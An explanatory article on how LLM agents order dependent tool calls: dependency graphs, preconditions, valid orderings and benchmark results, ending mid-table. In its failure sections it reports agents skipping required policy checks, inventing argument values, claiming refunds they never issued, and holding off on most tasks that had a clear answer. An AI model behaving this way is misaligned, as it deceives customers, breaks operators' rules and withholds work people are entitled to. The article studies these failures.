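# Reliability of LLM agents that make dependent API calls: skipped prerequisites, wrong order and dependency graphs

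## How an agent calls external services

A large language model produces text, so it cannot look up a bank charge or send an email on its own. To make this possible, developers connect it to outside services through their APIs (application programming interfaces), the sets of requests that those services accept from other programs. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by making such requests, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Each request, or call, names one function and supplies the arguments it needs. "Tool call", "function call" and "API call" all mean roughly this. An ordinary program called the harness runs the calls and returns the results to the model.

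Many tasks take several calls, and later calls often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent can't refund a charge before it knows which charge to refund. Yet agents sometimes make calls in the wrong order or skip a required earlier call. Knowing what input the model receives when it writes a call, and what the harness then does with that call, helps explain these errors.

### A refund in seven calls

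For example, a customer writes to an online shop because it charged them twice for the same order. The message contains the customer's email address and country. The shop's support agent can call seven functions. The last column shows how long each service takes to respond.

| Label | Function | Takes | Returns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `find_customer` | email address | `customer_id` | 0.4 s |
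| B | `list_charges` | `customer_id` | `charge_id`, `amount` | 0.8 s |
| C | `get_refund_policy` | country | the refund rules there | 0.6 s |
| D | `get_contact_preference` | `customer_id` | `channel` (email, say, or text message) | 0.5 s |
| G | `unlock_account` | `customer_id` | nothing that another call takes | 0.3 s |
| E | `issue_refund` | `charge_id`, `amount` | `refund_id` | 1.2 s |
| F | `send_notice` | `customer_id`, `refund_id`, `channel` | nothing that another call takes | 0.3 s |

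The letters are labels and don't give the order of the calls, but the table shows part of it. `issue_refund` takes the two values that `list_charges` returns, and `send_notice` needs values from three calls (A, D and E).

### One cycle, step by step

The developer guide OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the cycle into five steps. For the first call of the refund they go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message together with a description of each function: its name, a sentence or two on what it does, and its arguments with their types.
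2. The model responds with a structured call instead of an answer to the customer. The call consists of the name `find_customer`, the email address as its argument, and an identifier. Nothing has happened at the shop yet, because the model has only written down a request.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the matching code, which queries the shop's customer database.
4. The harness sends the model a second request. This one contains everything from before, plus the model's own call and its result. The identifier ties the result to the call.
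5. The model writes its answer to the customer or, as here, emits more calls, and the cycle starts again.

The result of step 4 is now in the model's context, the text available to the model when it writes its next response. The model can therefore pass the `customer_id` to `list_charges`. It can only guess information that is not in the context or recall it from training.

Many services now offer their functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The cycle stays the same, except that the harness first requests a list of functions from a server and passes it to the model. According to the specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call can return a normal result or an error in plain words, such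 as a message that a departure date must be in the future. The harness should show the model this error so that the model can correct itself and retry. Since July 2026, a server can also request more input, such as a user name or a confirmation, and the harness then repeats the call with the answer attached.

Failures are easier to handle when the service returns an explicit error, but some don't produce one. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, sorted through 57,240 issue and pull-request threads from 1,774 public MCP projects. Of the failures in their fault profile, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were results with wrong or malformed content and no error message, and 9.7% were responses that came late or never. These are shares of what people reported on GitHub, and they probably don't match how often each type of failure happens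 in operation. Still, a model that reconsiders only after it receives an error will miss some failures.

### What a function description leaves out

Here is a description of `issue_refund` in the format that OpenAI's guide uses:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds a charge to the customer.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
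      "charge_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["charge_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The part under "parameters" is a schema, a formal statement of which fields the arguments must have and of what type. With "strict" switched on, OpenAI guarantees that the model's calls fit the schema. This guarantee covers only fields and types, so a `charge_id` that the model made up still passes if it is a string. The schema also doesn't cover the refund policy or the locked account, though the shop may well want the agent to deal with both before any money moves.

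Standard schemas describe how to call a tool, but not when the call is appropriate, what state it requires or what state it produces (Babu and Iyer, 2026, *Contract2Tool*). *AgentSkiller* (2026) gives the example of a list of three functions, `login`, `buy_item` and `logout`. A person can use common sense to infer the order from the names, but the list doesn't specify it. Tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol have fields for a name, a title, a description, icons, input and output schemas, and annotations, but they also have no field for what must happen first. Even the description is optional in the protocol's current draft.

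If a prerequisite is stated at all, it is usually in free text. *HyperAgent* (2026) notes that documentation often describes conditions on the environment that the input parameters don't show. OpenAI's guide recommends using the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to explain when and when not to use each function. It also proposes an "intern test" to check whether an intern could use the function correctly with only what the model was given. However, the guide suggests shortening descriptions where possible if a developer reaches the context length limit, and a developer doing so could easily cut a sentence about an earlier call.

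In practice, most free-text tool descriptions state only the tool's basic function. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified the descriptions of 1,856 MCP tools and found that 65.19% fit this pattern. A further 27.75% include some operational constraint, such as input requirements or scope of use, and 7.00% include security guidance. Since operational constraints cover more than prerequisites, the share of descriptions that name an earlier call is presumably well below 27.75%. Descriptions of individual parameters contain constraints much more often (77.21%), but these will tend to concern the parameter's value rather than earlier calls.

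Rules can also be in a separate document. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline, and gives the agent typed functions and a written policy. One shop function exchanges items from a delivered order. Its signature lists an order number, two lists of items and a payment method, but the rule that the order's status must be "delivered" is in the policy. The API enforces some of the rules, for example by returning an error if the agent uses a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules depend entirely on the agent. The airline's baggage allowances differ by membership and cabin class, but the booking function accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

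The Model Context Protocol dropped sessions in July 2026, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to keep track of what earlier calls did. The new guidance is for a server that needs this information to return an identifier, called a handle, and require it as an argument in later calls. For example, `create_basket` returns a `basket_id`, which `add_item` requires. According to the Model Context Protocol, "the model is responsible for carrying `basket_id` forward". The handle makes the dependency visible to the model in the schema. This doesn't help with a rule like "read the policy first" unless someone redesigns the function to require proof that the policy was read.

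OpenAI's guide suggests merging functions that always run in sequence. For example, the shop could have `send_notice` look up the contact preference itself, so the agent would have one fewer call to put in the right order.

### Reads and writes

A read only fetches information, while a write changes something outside the agent. In the refund, A, B, C and D are reads, and G, E and F are writes, which unlock an account, move money and send a message. Real sets of functions often have a similar mix. In τ-bench, the shop has 7 writes and 8 other functions, and the airline has 6 writes and 7 others.

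If the agent makes a read too early, it gets an error or unhelpful information and can usually repeat the read easily. An early write is harder to fix, because making the right calls afterwards doesn't undo a payment that has already left or a message the customer has already read.

The harness can't tell from the schema whether a function reads or writes, so the Model Context Protocol has optional annotations. `readOnlyHint` marks a function that changes nothing, `destructiveHint` one whose changes may destroy something, and `idempotentHint` one that is safe to repeat with the same arguments. The last would matter a good deal for `issue_refund`, since a retry could pay the customer twice. By default, the harness should treat a function without annotations as a write that may be destructive and isn't safe to repeat. But Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post from March, concedes that many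 servers ship without annotations, that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, and that a dishonest server can supply false annotations. The annotations also describe each function by itself, so an accurate set would mark `issue_refund` as a write but wouldn't connect it to `get_refund_policy`.

### Several calls in one response

A response can also contain several calls. Once `find_customer` has returned, the model can request B, C and D together, writing all three before it sees any of their results. Vendors call these parallel tool calls. The name is slightly misleading because the model only emits the calls together, and the harness determines whether they run at the same time.

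Models now normally make several tool calls in one response. OpenAI's guide tells developers to assume that a response contains several calls, and lets them set `parallel_tool_calls` to false if they want at most one. Anthropic also allows several by default, with a setting to turn this off. The reason is speed. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) explains that calling tools one at a time adds a round trip to the model for each call. For developers whose agents batch too little, Anthropic supplies a prompt that tells the model to "err on the side of maximizing parallel tool calls".

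The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the developer choose the order in which the calls run. The harness may run them at once, one after another, or in some mixture. Anthropic advises that independent reads are usually safe to run at the same time, and that functions with side effects, shared state or ordering requirements may be better run in sequence. The harness returns one result per call, all in a single message, including an error for any call it did not run. Anthropic requires running the calls in the order given and stopping at the first failure only for its tools that operate a computer or a browser. The Model Context Protocol does not specify an order. Model Context Protocol (2025) removed the option of bundling several requests into one message, so a harness sends each call as a separate request and controls when to send it.

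A model may emit calls in the same response that depend on each other. In some cases it lacks the information to write the second call correctly. If it emits `list_charges` and `issue_refund` together, it has no `charge_id` yet and must make one up. The dependency between `unlock_account` and `issue_refund` is harder to notice, because once the model has the list of charges, it has every argument that both functions need. But if the payment service rejects refunds on locked accounts and the harness runs both calls at once, the refund may arrive first and fail.

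In June 2026, Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* described the calls in one response as unordered. It said that Claude, Anthropic's model, issues dependent calls in separate turns but might occasionally batch a "create" with an "update" of the same thing. Anthropic said developers didn't need to detect this in advance and could run every call, return errors for any that failed, and let Claude try again. By November, Anthropic also listed running the batch in sequence and stopping at the first failure as a valid strategy, and suggested a line for the system prompt: "Only batch tool calls that are independent of each other."

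Run-and-retry seems reasonable for the locked account because the service returns an error. It doesn't catch a refund that breaks the shop's policy if the payment service doesn't check that policy, because the refund goes through without an error. Running the batch in sequence doesn't help either if the model never requested the policy or requested it last.

### Traces

An agent's trace is the record of the calls it made, in order, with their results. One successful trace of the refund is A, B, C, D, G, E, F. Babu and Iyer record six things for every call: the state before it, the function, the arguments, whether it succeeded, the output, and the state after it. Their tools were simulated, so the full state was available. A harness that calls real services will often lack the states before and after each call.

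It also helps to note which calls came from the same response. If a trace shows C and then E, the agent may have read the policy and then issued the refund. Or it may have requested both in one response, deciding on the refund before it had seen the policy. In that case, the log only shows the order in which the harness ran the calls.

The final state of the database can't replace a trace of the agent's calls. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues score an agent by whether the database ends up as it should and whether the agent's messages to the customer contain the required information. They point out that an agent can violate the policy by returning an order without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks. Reads don't change the database, so a refund issued without reading the policy can leave it in the same state as one issued after reading it.

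## What makes one call depend on another

In the refund example, `issue_refund` must come after three other calls, each for a different reason. `list_charges` supplies its arguments, `unlock_account` removes the lock that would make the refund fail, and the shop's rules require the agent to read the refund policy before transferring any money.

### Data, state and policy dependencies

A prerequisite is whatever has to be true, known or done before the agent makes a given call. The three prerequisites above correspond to three kinds of dependency:

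- In a data dependency, a call needs a value that only an earlier call returns.
- In a state dependency, a call works only after an earlier call has put the service in the right state.
- In a policy dependency, a rule requires an earlier call, though the service would accept the later one without it.

A dependency graph shows the calls as nodes, with an arrow from each call to every call that must wait for it. The refund has eight arrows:

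| Arrow | Kind | Why the second call waits |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | data | `list_charges` takes `customer_id` |
| A→D | data | `get_contact_preference` takes `customer_id` |
| A→G | data | `unlock_account` takes `customer_id` |
| B→E | data | `issue_refund` takes `charge_id` and `amount` |
| D→F | data | `send_notice` takes `channel` |
| E→F | data | `send_notice` takes `refund_id` |
| G→E | state | the payment service rejects refunds on a locked account |
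| C→E | policy | the shop's rules require the agent to read the refund policy first |

`send_notice` also takes the `customer_id` that A returns, so strictly there is a ninth arrow, A→F. The graph can leave it out without changing which orders are allowed, because the path through D already puts A before F, as does the path through B and E. However, a program that checks where each argument came from would still need a record that F's `customer_id` comes from A.

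If the agent makes a call too early, a data dependency leaves it to make up the missing value, while with a state dependency the service often returns an error the agent can learn from. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a simulated phone. A user asks the agent to send a text message while cellular service is off. The agent calls `send_message`, gets a connection error, turns the service on and tries again. These dependencies can also be nested, since the agent can't turn on cellular service while the phone is in low battery mode. The user doesn't mention either setting, and no value passes between the calls.

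A broken state dependency doesn't always produce an error, though. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit a program, restart the server and then run a test. The server runs the old code until the restart, so a test run before then can return a normal result for the wrong version. "Works" in the definition of a state dependency therefore has to mean that the call does what the task needs, not just that it returns without an error.

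When an agent violates a policy dependency, the refund still goes through and its result doesn't show the mistake. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such rules in five settings, including a bank and a motor vehicle office. For example, an agent must verify that a vehicle has valid insurance before renewing its registration. Each test has two versions with the same functions and database. In one version, code checks the rules before every action. In the other, the rules are only in the agent's prompt and no code enforces them.

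By the definitions above, the insurance rule works like a state dependency in the first version, because the system itself enforces the condition, and is a policy dependency in the second. So a dependency's type depends on the design of the service as well as on the task. For example, redesigning `issue_refund` to require proof that the agent read the policy would turn C→E into a data dependency.

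### Preconditions and effects

Robot planning offers a more formal way to describe dependencies. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. The program represents each action by its name and parameters, its preconditions, and its effects. The effects are an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that may no longer be true. For example, pushing a box from one place to another requires the box and the robot to be at the first place. When the robot goes from a to b, the program deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". It assumes that facts on neither list stay the same.

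In this format, three of the refund calls look roughly like this:

```
get_refund_policy
  requires: country known
  adds:     refund policy read

unlock_account
  requires: customer_id known
  adds:     account unlocked
  deletes:  account locked

issue_refund
  requires: charge_id known, amount known    (data)
            account unlocked                 (state)
            refund policy read               (policy)
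            charge not yet refunded
  adds:     refund_id known, charge refunded
  deletes:  charge not yet refunded
```

These lists determine the arrows. If one call adds a fact that another requires, and the fact wasn't already true, the second call must come after the first. C has no incoming arrow because the customer's message already contains the country. No call has to establish "charge not yet refunded" either, because it is true at the start. But `issue_refund` deletes that fact, so a second refund of the same charge would not meet its preconditions.

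So a prerequisite is a condition, and an earlier call is one way to meet it. If the account had never been locked, the agent could skip `unlock_account`. *HyperAgent* applies the same idea to inputs. Some are already available from the user's request or earlier calls, so the calls the agent still needs depend on what it already has. The paper also distinguishes an output that supplies another call's input from an effect that meets another call's precondition, such as a login that a protected call requires.

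Sometimes any one of several calls can meet a condition. One rule in *AgentOrca* lets a person prove their identity with either an account password or a social security number. Ordinary arrows can't express this, because a call has to wait for every call that has an arrow pointing to it. Either the graph needs a special "or" node, or it has to be built after the agent has chosen one of the two checks. Other rules in the benchmark require two checks, either in any order or in a fixed order.

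Babu and Iyer adapt the STRIPS format to agents. Their contract for a tool lists the state variables the tool requires and produces, along with a risk label and an optional cost. Both an identifier and a changed calendar event count as state variables, so data and state dependencies have the same form. But the contract has no delete list, so it can't record that one call undoes something another call needs.

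### When two calls can swap or overlap

To decide whether the order of two calls matters, one can look at what each call reads and writes. The standard test is Bernstein's conditions, which Arthur Bernstein published in 1966 for finding parts of a program that can run in parallel. Let R(x) be the set of things that call x reads, and W(x) the set of things that it writes. Two calls x and y may swap or overlap only if they meet all three conditions:

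- R(x) ∩ W(y) = ∅
- W(x) ∩ R(y) = ∅
- W(x) ∩ W(y) = ∅

In other words, neither call writes anything that the other reads or writes. B and D pass because they only read. G and E fail because G writes the account's status, which the payment service reads when it processes E.

The conditions are symmetrical, so if two calls fail them, the order matters, but the conditions don't show which order is right. In an ordinary program, the programmer has already put the instructions in order, and a compiler only has to preserve the result. An agent's task has no given order, so the order has to come from the preconditions. E requires an unlocked account and G provides one, so G must come first.

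The answer also depends on how finely one divides the data. G changes the account's status and D reads the contact preference, so the two can run at the same time if these count as separate items. If the whole customer record counts as one item, the same pair fails the test and one call waits unnecessarily. The test can also be too strict when the order of two writes doesn't matter. For example, two calls that each add a different tag to an order fail the test because both write to its list of tags, but the shop may not care which tag comes first.

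It's often hard to know what an agent's tool call reads or changes. Yu and colleagues point out that tool calls don't declare what they read. Their system starts an agent's likely next calls early, so it has to trace which files each call used. If it can't capture a call's reads or effects, it runs that call in the normal order.

*S-Bus* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, divides an agent's reads into observable ones, which are requests to fetch data, and hidden ones, which are references to shared data in the agent's conversation history. An agent may act on something it fetched many steps ago, and the service receiving the new call can't detect that.

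Bernstein's conditions can miss a policy dependency because of hidden reads. `get_refund_policy` (C) writes nothing at the shop, and the payment service never reads the policy, so C and E could run in either order if only the services' reads and writes counted. The conflict appears when the model's context also counts as a place that calls can write to, because C puts the policy there and the model should read it before deciding on the refund. The same applies to data dependencies, since A puts a `customer_id` in the context and the model copies it into B. This analysis is useful only if it tracks individual items in the context. If the whole context were a single item, every result would change it and every new call would read it, so no two calls could overlap.

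### Habitual order and conditional calls

Some calls usually come in a certain order even though nothing requires it. A support agent may nearly always list the charges before it looks up the refund policy, but swapping the two does no harm. *AgentSkiller* calls this "storyline flow" and gives the example of viewing an item before adding it to a cart. It treats this kind of order as a soft constraint, and state and data dependencies as hard constraints.

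Habitual order seems to be common. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge the relations among 50,011 tools. The resulting graph has 43,087 hard arrows, where one tool needs a value or state that another produces, and 104,416 soft ones (about 71% of the total), where the order isn't mandatory and may vary with the task. In 5,258 pairs of tools, there is an arrow in each direction. Two particular calls can't both wait for each other, but arrows in both directions can make sense for two functions, because an agent can call a function more than once. For example, it might read a record to get the value for an update and later read it again to see the result. A graph for a particular task should therefore have one node per call, even if several calls use the same function.

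A policy dependency can easily look like a habit. The definition of a hard arrow in *ParaAgent* would exclude C→E, because the refund needs no value or state from the policy lookup. To tell a policy dependency from a habit, one can ask what would go wrong if the calls were swapped. If a value would be missing, it's a data dependency, and if a service would be in the wrong state, it's a state dependency. If a rule would be broken, it's a policy dependency, which only someone who knows the rule can recognize. If nothing would go wrong, the order is a habit and the agent can ignore it.

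In a control dependency, the result of one call determines whether a later call should happen. If the refund policy rules out refunds after 30 days, an agent that reads the policy and then issues a late refund has made the calls in the order that the arrow C→E requires, but it should not have issued the refund. *AgentOrca* checks both whether the agent made the required verification calls first and whether it made the right decision based on their results.

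Other work puts these conditions in the graph itself. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a customer support benchmark, represents a business procedure as a graph of tasks, with conditions that select the next task while the agent is working. *IACM-RL* (2026) includes instructions for building a dependency graph, under which two functions are related if the output of one either is a premise for executing the other or supplies part of its input. In the paper's example of a premise, one call's result determines whether the agent can download a certain file.

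Control dependencies limit how much of a graph anyone can draw in advance. If `list_charges` shows only one charge, the customer was wrong about the double payment, and calls E and F are no longer needed. The eight arrows in the refund graph show the case where all seven calls are made.

### Many valid orders

The arrows determine the order of some pairs of calls but not others. B must come before E, but B and C can come in either order. Mathematicians call this a partial order. A valid order is any sequence of the calls in which each one comes after everything it depends on, and a partial order usually allows several.

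Seven calls can come in 7! = 5,040 sequences. To count the valid ones for the refund, start from the end:

1. F is always last, because every other call has a path of arrows leading to it.
2. The sixth call must be one that only F waits for, so it is either E or D.
3. If E is sixth, A, B, C, D and G fill the first five places. A comes before B, D and G, which can follow in 3! = 6 orders. C can go in any of the 5 places, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 orders.
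4. If D is sixth, E is fifth, because it waits for A, B, C and G. A comes before B and G, which can follow in 2 orders, and C can go in any of 4 places. This makes 2 × 4 = 8 orders.

The total is 38, less than 1% of all sequences. An agent that put the calls in random order would almost always fail, but a test that accepted only one reference sequence would reject the other 37 correct sequences. Lu and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark by marking certain events as milestones, connecting them with arrows and accepting any order that follows the arrows. In the text message task, the agent may look up the contact before or after it turns on cellular service, as long as it does both before sending the message.

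Without the policy dependency, C could go anywhere in the sequence and there would be 56 valid orders. The services would accept all 56, but in 18 of them the agent would issue the refund before reading the policy.

Since a trace is always a sequence, it can suggest dependencies that don't exist. Yu and colleagues examined six consecutive calls by a coding agent that was building a copy of the chat program Slack. They compared what the calls read and wrote, and found that the longest chain of dependent calls had only four.

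### Three hard cases

A refund call depends on the agent having been given the `charge_id`, either by `list_charges` or by the customer. If the customer's message includes it, the agent doesn't need to call `list_charges`. If the agent guesses the value, it hasn't met the prerequisite, even when the refund goes to the right charge, because it had no information to distinguish a right guess from a wrong one when it made the call.

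Benchmark scoring tends to follow this view as well. In one task, Lu and colleagues withhold the tool that returns the current time and provide another that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the second tool. Any call to that tool scores zero. *AgentOrca* compares the agent's calls with a graph of the required checks, so an agent that skips the checks and guesses the right decision also fails.

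An agent can guess a value even when it makes the calls in the right order. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy for the request "Pay my Acme invoice". The policy blocks a payment if the agent hasn't read the list of invoices, if the payment goes to another vendor, or if the agent made up the amount. An agent that reads the list and then invents an amount passes the first check but fails the last. A data dependency therefore requires both that the earlier call come first and that the later call use the value the earlier call returned.

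A guessed value can also do damage when it happens to match the real one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on infrastructure tasks in which a record could change between the agent's read and its write. One safeguard allowed a write only if the version number the model supplied matched the record's current version. Some models often supplied a different number from the one they had seen, and if a change happened to move the record to that number, the check passed. This let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions in the main test. When the harness supplied the version from its own record of the read, no unsafe writes got through.

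The same study also helps explain the second hard case, a read that has gone stale. Suppose the agent lists the charges, a human colleague refunds the duplicate, and the agent then refunds it again. The agent's calls are in a valid order and every value came from the right place, but "charge not yet refunded" is no longer true. In STRIPS, facts stay the same unless an action changes them, but here someone other than the agent changed one. The dependency graph can't show this because it contains only the agent's own calls.

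Requiring that nothing has changed since the read is stricter than the task needs. Zheng and colleagues distinguish changes that make an action unsafe from changes that don't. In their example, an agent is about to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, that has passed validation. If the validation result then changes to "failed", the agent must stop. If someone only updates an audit field, the version number changes but the promotion is still safe.

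In their database tests, checking that the version was unchanged blocked 80% of the harmless cases, while checking the actual conditions blocked none. Neither check allowed an unsafe write under the conditions they had declared, but the condition check missed all five hazards they had left out of its list. This fits the idea that a prerequisite is a condition. `issue_refund` needs the charge to be open when the money moves, and an earlier read is only evidence of that.

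The third case is about copying files. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pairs correct next calls with plausible but wrong ones to test models that grade an agent's individual steps. In one example, the agent has found some files and the user asks it to copy them to a backup folder. The wrong call is `cp` with the files' paths. The agent understood the request, but this version of `cp` only works if the source and destination are both in the current directory, so the agent must first call `cd` to change directory. `cd` doesn't return anything that `cp` takes as an argument, so this is a state dependency, where the state is the agent's current directory.

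This state causes another problem if the agent has to copy files in two directories. The steps are `cd1`, `cp1`, `cd2` and `cp2`, with arrows `cd1`→`cp1` and `cd2`→`cp2`. These arrows allow six orders, but only two of them work. The order `cd1`, `cd2`, `cp1`, `cp2` fails because `cp1` runs in the wrong directory, even though each copy comes after its own change of directory. In STRIPS terms, `cd2` deletes the fact that `cp1` requires. A contract without a delete list would not record this conflict, but Bernstein's conditions detect it, because `cp1` reads the current directory and `cd2` writes it.

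No fixed set of arrows allows exactly the two orders that work, since the agent may finish either directory first. A developer can add the arrow `cp1`→`cd2`, which rules out all the bad orders but also one of the good ones.

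## Kinds of failure: skipped, misordered and premature calls

A call is premature if the agent makes it before meeting its prerequisites. Suppose the support agent issues the refund (E) before reading the refund policy (C). The agent has skipped a prerequisite if it never reads the policy, or misordered the calls if it reads the policy afterwards. The traces are identical up to the refund, so an observer can't tell at that point which failure it will be.

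### Failures in the refund example

An agent can depart from the correct trace A, B, C, D, G, E, F in several ways, and the service catches only some of them:

| Failure | What the agent does | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped prerequisite (state) | never unlocks the account (no G) | rejects the refund |
| Skipped prerequisite (policy) | never reads the refund policy (no C) | issues the refund |
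| Misordered call (state) | tries the refund, then unlocks the account (E before G) | rejects the refund, but accepts a retry |
| Misordered call (policy) | issues the refund, then reads the policy (E before C) | issues the refund |
| Dependent calls in one batch | requests the list of charges and the refund together (B and E), with an invented `charge_id` | rejects the refund, unless the ID matches a real charge |
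| Wrong target | refunds another of the customer's charges, or another customer's charge | issues the refund |
| Stale value | refunds a charge that a colleague has refunded in the meantime | rejects the refund if it checks for earlier ones, and otherwise pays twice |
| Unfinished workflow | issues the refund but never sends the notice (no F) | has nothing to reject |

Whether a service rejects a call depends on what the service checks. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, count a call as executable if the function is available, the arguments fit the schema, the explicit preconditions hold, and the call refers only to earlier values that exist. A call that refunds the wrong charge can meet all four conditions.

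Models invent arguments outside of batches too. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) found that, on tasks that take several function calls, models most often failed by using values they hadn't obtained yet or values that were wrong. In one run, GPT-5 skipped required calls and tried the target function with irrelevant values. A study reviewed in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that when the user leaves out a required value, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it.

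The harm from an invented value depends partly on the service's design. If charge IDs are long random strings, a guess will almost never match a real charge and the agent will get an error, but if they are consecutive numbers, a guess may well refund a stranger. An invented `amount` is harder to catch because any number up to the size of the charge looks valid. A model may also pass a real identifier of the wrong kind, such as an order number in place of a `charge_id`. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, records a similar mix-up by GPT-4o. The schema allows the swap if both identifiers are strings, but the service should find no charge with that number.

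An unfinished workflow can leave things worse than before the agent started. If an agent unlocks an account to issue a refund and then stops, the customer has no refund and the account stays unlocked for no reason. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) separates agents that stop without making any write from agents that make only some of the required writes. If the agent made no writes, someone can usually restart the task from the beginning, but if it made some, they first have to find out which ones went through.

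Sometimes the agent can't tell whether a call succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that most agent systems assume a call either succeeds or fails, while real services can time out after the harness has sent the request. If `issue_refund` times out, the refund may or may not have gone through. An agent that retries may pay the customer twice, and one that moves on may announce a refund that never happened. Looking up the charge first doesn't always show which happened, because some services take a while to show an update and the agent may read a stale value.

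### Failures that count as successes

When the service accepts a bad call, a test that checks only the outcome often accepts it too. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined traces with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents' instructions required them to use a `calculate` function for arithmetic. In 11 instances the agent did the arithmetic in its reply instead, for example writing that $248 + $259 = $507. That sum is correct, so skipping the call did no harm there, but an agent with this habit will eventually get one wrong.

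*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases more broadly. It ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and had GPT-5 judge each transcript on six requirements, including following the policy, describing it correctly, and doing what the agent claims to have done. About 27% of GPT-5's successes broke at least one requirement, compared with 76% of Mistral-Large-3's on the shop tasks and 78% on the airline tasks.

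These figures overstate how often successful agents skip or misorder calls, since several of the requirements concern only what the agent tells the customer. A manual review of all 131 flawed successes from the airline confirmed about 94% of them. Actions that broke the policy made up 35% of the errors for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 24% for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5 also repeatedly agreed to do something, got the customer's confirmation, and never made the call. In the refund example, this agent would tell the customer that the refund is coming without having issued it.

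An agent can make every required call in a valid order and still not use the results. *ToolFailBench* (2026) separately labels models that skip a required tool, models that call it but ignore what it returns, and models that add made-up details to the result. An agent that reads the refund policy and then issues a refund the policy forbids would get the second label.

### The right function on the wrong target

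Suppose `list_charges` returns three charges, two for the same order and one for a gift card, and the agent refunds the gift card. It called the right functions in a valid order and took the `charge_id` from the right earlier call. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, call this an entity binding failure, in which the agent picks the correct tool but connects the user's words to the wrong person, document, event or record.

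One study tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the address book lists more than one Alex. Each model attempted each task under six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. Under the four methods that required the models to act, they never chose the wrong tool but acted on the wrong target in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs.

The average combines very different error rates for different kinds of task. When models acted directly, they chose the wrong target in every task where the right calendar event depended on timing, and in 20% of runs where people shared a name. They made no errors with similar customer accounts, near-duplicate records or different versions of a document. The rate was also 100% for truly ambiguous requests, because the study counted any action on these as wrong and gave the models no option to ask. These requests account for about a third of the wrong-target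 actions under direct execution. The study shows that the failure exists and that tests of tool choice miss it, but "a quarter of runs" is weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real shop.

The other two methods let the model ask for clarification or hold off when it wasn't sure of the target. Neither produced any wrong-target actions, but the share of tasks completed fell from about 74% to 31.7% and 26.0%. The paper reports no unnecessary clarification, but it counts this only on tasks where a single target was plausible. Under the method that completed 31.7%, the model held off in the other 68.3% of runs. Only about 8% of all runs had truly ambiguous requests, so in about 60% of runs the model held off even though there was a right answer.

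### Which failures are common

Measuring how often agents skip or misorder calls requires comparing many traces with the rules that applied. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that turns a written manual into tasks and into checks that a program can run on a trace. Their benchmark has 285 tasks in six domains. The shop, airline and telecom domains come from τ²-bench. The other three are a company's purchasing and travel desk, an aircraft cabin-safety manual, and the doctor's job in the video game Sneaky Sasquatch. The longest manual has 16,644 words, and the largest set of functions has 148.

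The pipeline works as follows:

1. A program splits the manual into chunks, and a language model links the ones that refer to each other. The pipeline then samples a few chunks and picks out the functions that matter for them.
2. The model writes a scenario with specific names and amounts, and fixes the facts behind it, such as whether an item is in stock.
3. The model writes the checks. A check can require a call with certain arguments, forbid a call, or require one call to come before or after another.
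4. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same chunks, which lists each function's preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS does.
5. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical formulas, looks for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but violates a precondition in the world model. It also looks for sequences that the world model allows but that fail exactly one check. A language model then decides what to repair, for up to five rounds.

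In one task, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The draft checks required the agent to call `check_inventory` and `assign_warehouse_picker`, but in either order. The solver found a sequence that assigned the picker first, which the world model did not allow, so the pipeline added a check that `check_inventory` comes first.

Of 703 generated tasks, 285 survived this process and a final inspection by the authors. GPT-5.4 wrote both the checks and the world model, so it could have misread the manual the same way twice, but the authors found no case of this. They discarded tasks with disagreements that the pipeline couldn't resolve. These disagreements came mainly from ambiguous passages, so the rules left in the benchmark are probably clearer than those in a typical manual.

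Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on each task: Qwen3.6 36B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 21B, Gemma 4 8B, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. None followed the manuals very reliably. On the telecom tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4-mini, passed 57% of its attempts, and it passed all five attempts on only 45% of the tasks. Over all domains, the agents failed 10,895 checks:

| Reason the check failed | Failed checks | Share |
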